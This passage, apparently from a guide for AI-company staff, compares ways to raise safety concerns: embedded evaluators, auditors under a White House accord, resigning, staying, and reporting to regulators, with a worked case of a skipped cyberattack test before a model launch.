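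If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the Apollo team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Zvi. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack.

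OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. Confirmation has a fair purpose, since an employee can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to correct. But the approval rule defeats the point of taking a concern to an evaluator, because the company learns who the worker is before the evaluator learns what she knows. She may also remember that OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR, of leaking, which he denies. Zvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so a report that it had broken one would fall outside their scope.

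### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

More evaluators are coming. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The one-page text is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor or single testing method.

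The Accord does not require auditors to hear from staff. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee is supposed to get its information from the teams that run the controls and from auditors and evaluators, so an engineer outside those teams is not a listed source. An auditor could still choose to interview her, but the auditor would be working under terms the company had negotiated.

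The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Staff still have time to ask that the auditor's contract include a published contact address and private interviews, and not limit the auditor to a list of approved speakers. If the company agrees, an employee who answers the auditor's questions will have its written permission, which Tomek Korbak apparently thought he had when he dealt with METR for OpenAI.

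### Leaving quietly

An insider who resigns without explanation faces the least conflict. She keeps her vested shares and her references, and stops contributing to work she thinks is wrong. If she is senior or hard to replace, her managers may wonder why she left.

An insider who resigns loses influence inside the company, and the people who hire her successor will probably choose someone less worried. If four members of a ten-person safety team share a concern and two of them leave, replacements who don't share it reduce the concerned group from 40% of the team to 20%. She also loses access to new evidence, and because AI companies release new models every few months, what she knows goes out of date quickly. She may lose access to the internal reporting channel and sign away rights on her last day, so she should show the exit agreement to her lawyer before she signs it.

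An employee who resigns can limit what is lost when she leaves by giving a written account of her reasons beforehand, while she still has access to the internal channel. An exit interview alone is a poor substitute, because HR may never pass on what she says to anyone who makes technical decisions.

### Staying and pressing from within

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies listen to staff partly because many people in them want to do the right thing, and partly because they fear they will struggle to keep employees and hire others if staff decide they work for the bad guys. On this view, a researcher who stays has influence that outsiders lack. She also knows which arguments will persuade which executives, and she will be there for the next decision.

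Wiblin's recent example is mixed evidence. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was privately promoting a draft federal bill that would have made it hard for the government to halt dangerous AI training and would have overridden state safety laws. Wiblin urged the company's staff to object. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part about state laws, and Dario Amodei admitted that the company could have handled it better. But the pressure visible to outsiders came from online critics after the text leaked. Wiblin also complains that Anthropic made it hard for insiders to object by promoting the bill privately.

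Staying can delay action indefinitely, because there may always be another internal step that seems worth trying. Vesting schedules reward staying, so an employee may mistake her financial interest for a strategic reason to stay. Her presence may also reassure others, since the company can point to its safety researchers as proof that it takes safety seriously.

Suppose she has a 3% chance each month of winning the argument. Over six months, her chance is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. If the release is two months away, her chance of winning before it is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%, and a later win may come too late. Staying is therefore a good choice for someone who has a particular decision to influence and enough time to do it, but a bad one for someone who only hopes that things will improve.

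One safeguard is to set a deadline and write down what would make her stop waiting. For example, she might decide to go to the attorney general if the company hasn't fixed the monitor by 1 March, or if it gives the agents wider access before then. She should show this to her lawyer or a trusted friend, who can remind her of it if she has found a new reason to wait when the date arrives.

### The routes compared

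The table runs roughly from least to most exposed, judged by how easily the company could connect the concern to the worker.

| Route | Who hears | Cover | What it can achieve | How it fails | What it closes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lawyer | The lawyer | Legal privilege | A safe plan | Cost and delay | Nothing |
| Question to an expert | The service and the experts | Anonymity, if no secrets | Shows whether the worry is sound | A vague question gets a vague answer | Nothing |
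| Leaving quietly | HR | Nothing to punish | Ends her own part | Nobody learns why | Evidence, internal channels |
| Support group | Its staff and lawyers | Privilege with lawyers only | Finds help and other witnesses | Can't order a change | Little, if she reveals no secrets |
| Report to a regulator through a lawyer | Officials | Confidentiality; statute for some concerns | Investigation, penalties | Too slow for a launch; may lack power | Little, unless details identify her |
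| Anonymous internal report | Compliance or a named officer | Anonymity; company policy | A fix before harm | No deadline; few people knew the facts | Surprise |
| Member of Congress | The member's office | Confidentiality by agreement | Letters, hearings | Publicity; no power to compel | Control of the story |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, sometimes the company | Company permission only | A public finding | Redaction; approval rules | Anonymity, at OpenAI |
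| Colleague or manager | Two or three people | Statute for some concerns | A fix within days | No record | Later anonymity |
| Written objection | The decision maker | As above | A reasoned reply on record | Agreement without change | Later anonymity |
| Board or its committee | Directors | As above | Can overrule executives | Directors rely on executives | Her manager's goodwill |
| Joint letter | Senior leaders, then often the press | Numbers | Can reverse a policy | Few signatures; leaks | Privacy |
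| Refusal of work | Managers | Statute if the work is illegal | Delay | Someone else does it | Her role, perhaps her job |

### A skipped safety test, by three routes

An engineer in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer that has promised, in its published safety framework, to test every final model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ten working days before a launch, she notices that the team has tested only an earlier version of the model. Six people know this. The omission is probably a breach of SB 53, so section 1102.5 protects her reports to people with authority over the matter and to government agencies.

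**Inside.** She calls a lawyer on the first day and notes the name of the test log but does not take the log. On the second day she writes to the person in charge of the launch. She quotes the framework, says she can find results only for the earlier version, and asks whether the team can run the three-day test on the final one. Someone may simply have forgotten, in which case the test goes ahead. If she is told that the earlier result is good enough, she files a formal report. At OpenAI she would report it as misconduct, because the company sets no deadlines for handling safety concerns. The first update could still come after the launch, so she also asks Compliance to inform the board's safety committee before the launch date. By this point everyone involved knows that she raised the concern.

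**The attorney general.** Her lawyer sends the attorney general's hotline a short account that gives the title and location of the log. The company doesn't know about the report. The office is unlikely to act within ten working days, and the launch goes ahead. Months later, the office may ask for the log, find the breach and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That could deter the company from skipping the next test, but this model has already reached the public untested.

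An evaluator at Anthropic can tell a member of the METR team that the results seem to come from the wrong version. METR can investigate, question the people responsible and publish a finding that Anthropic can't veto. METR can't delay the launch, but its questions may worry managers more than hers would. If she works at OpenAI and isn't on the list of approved staff, the Apollo team would have to inform the company before hearing her out. The missing test would also be outside Apollo's assignment, so she would have identified herself for nothing.

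With ten days left, the written request should come first, because only the company can run the test in time. Reporting to the attorney general through her lawyer on the same day has little downside and preserves the evidence if the request fails. If she has reason to think the person in charge skipped the test deliberately and is hiding it, she should report first, because the request would give that person time to alter the log. The attorney general should know the log exists before anyone at the company learns she has seen it.
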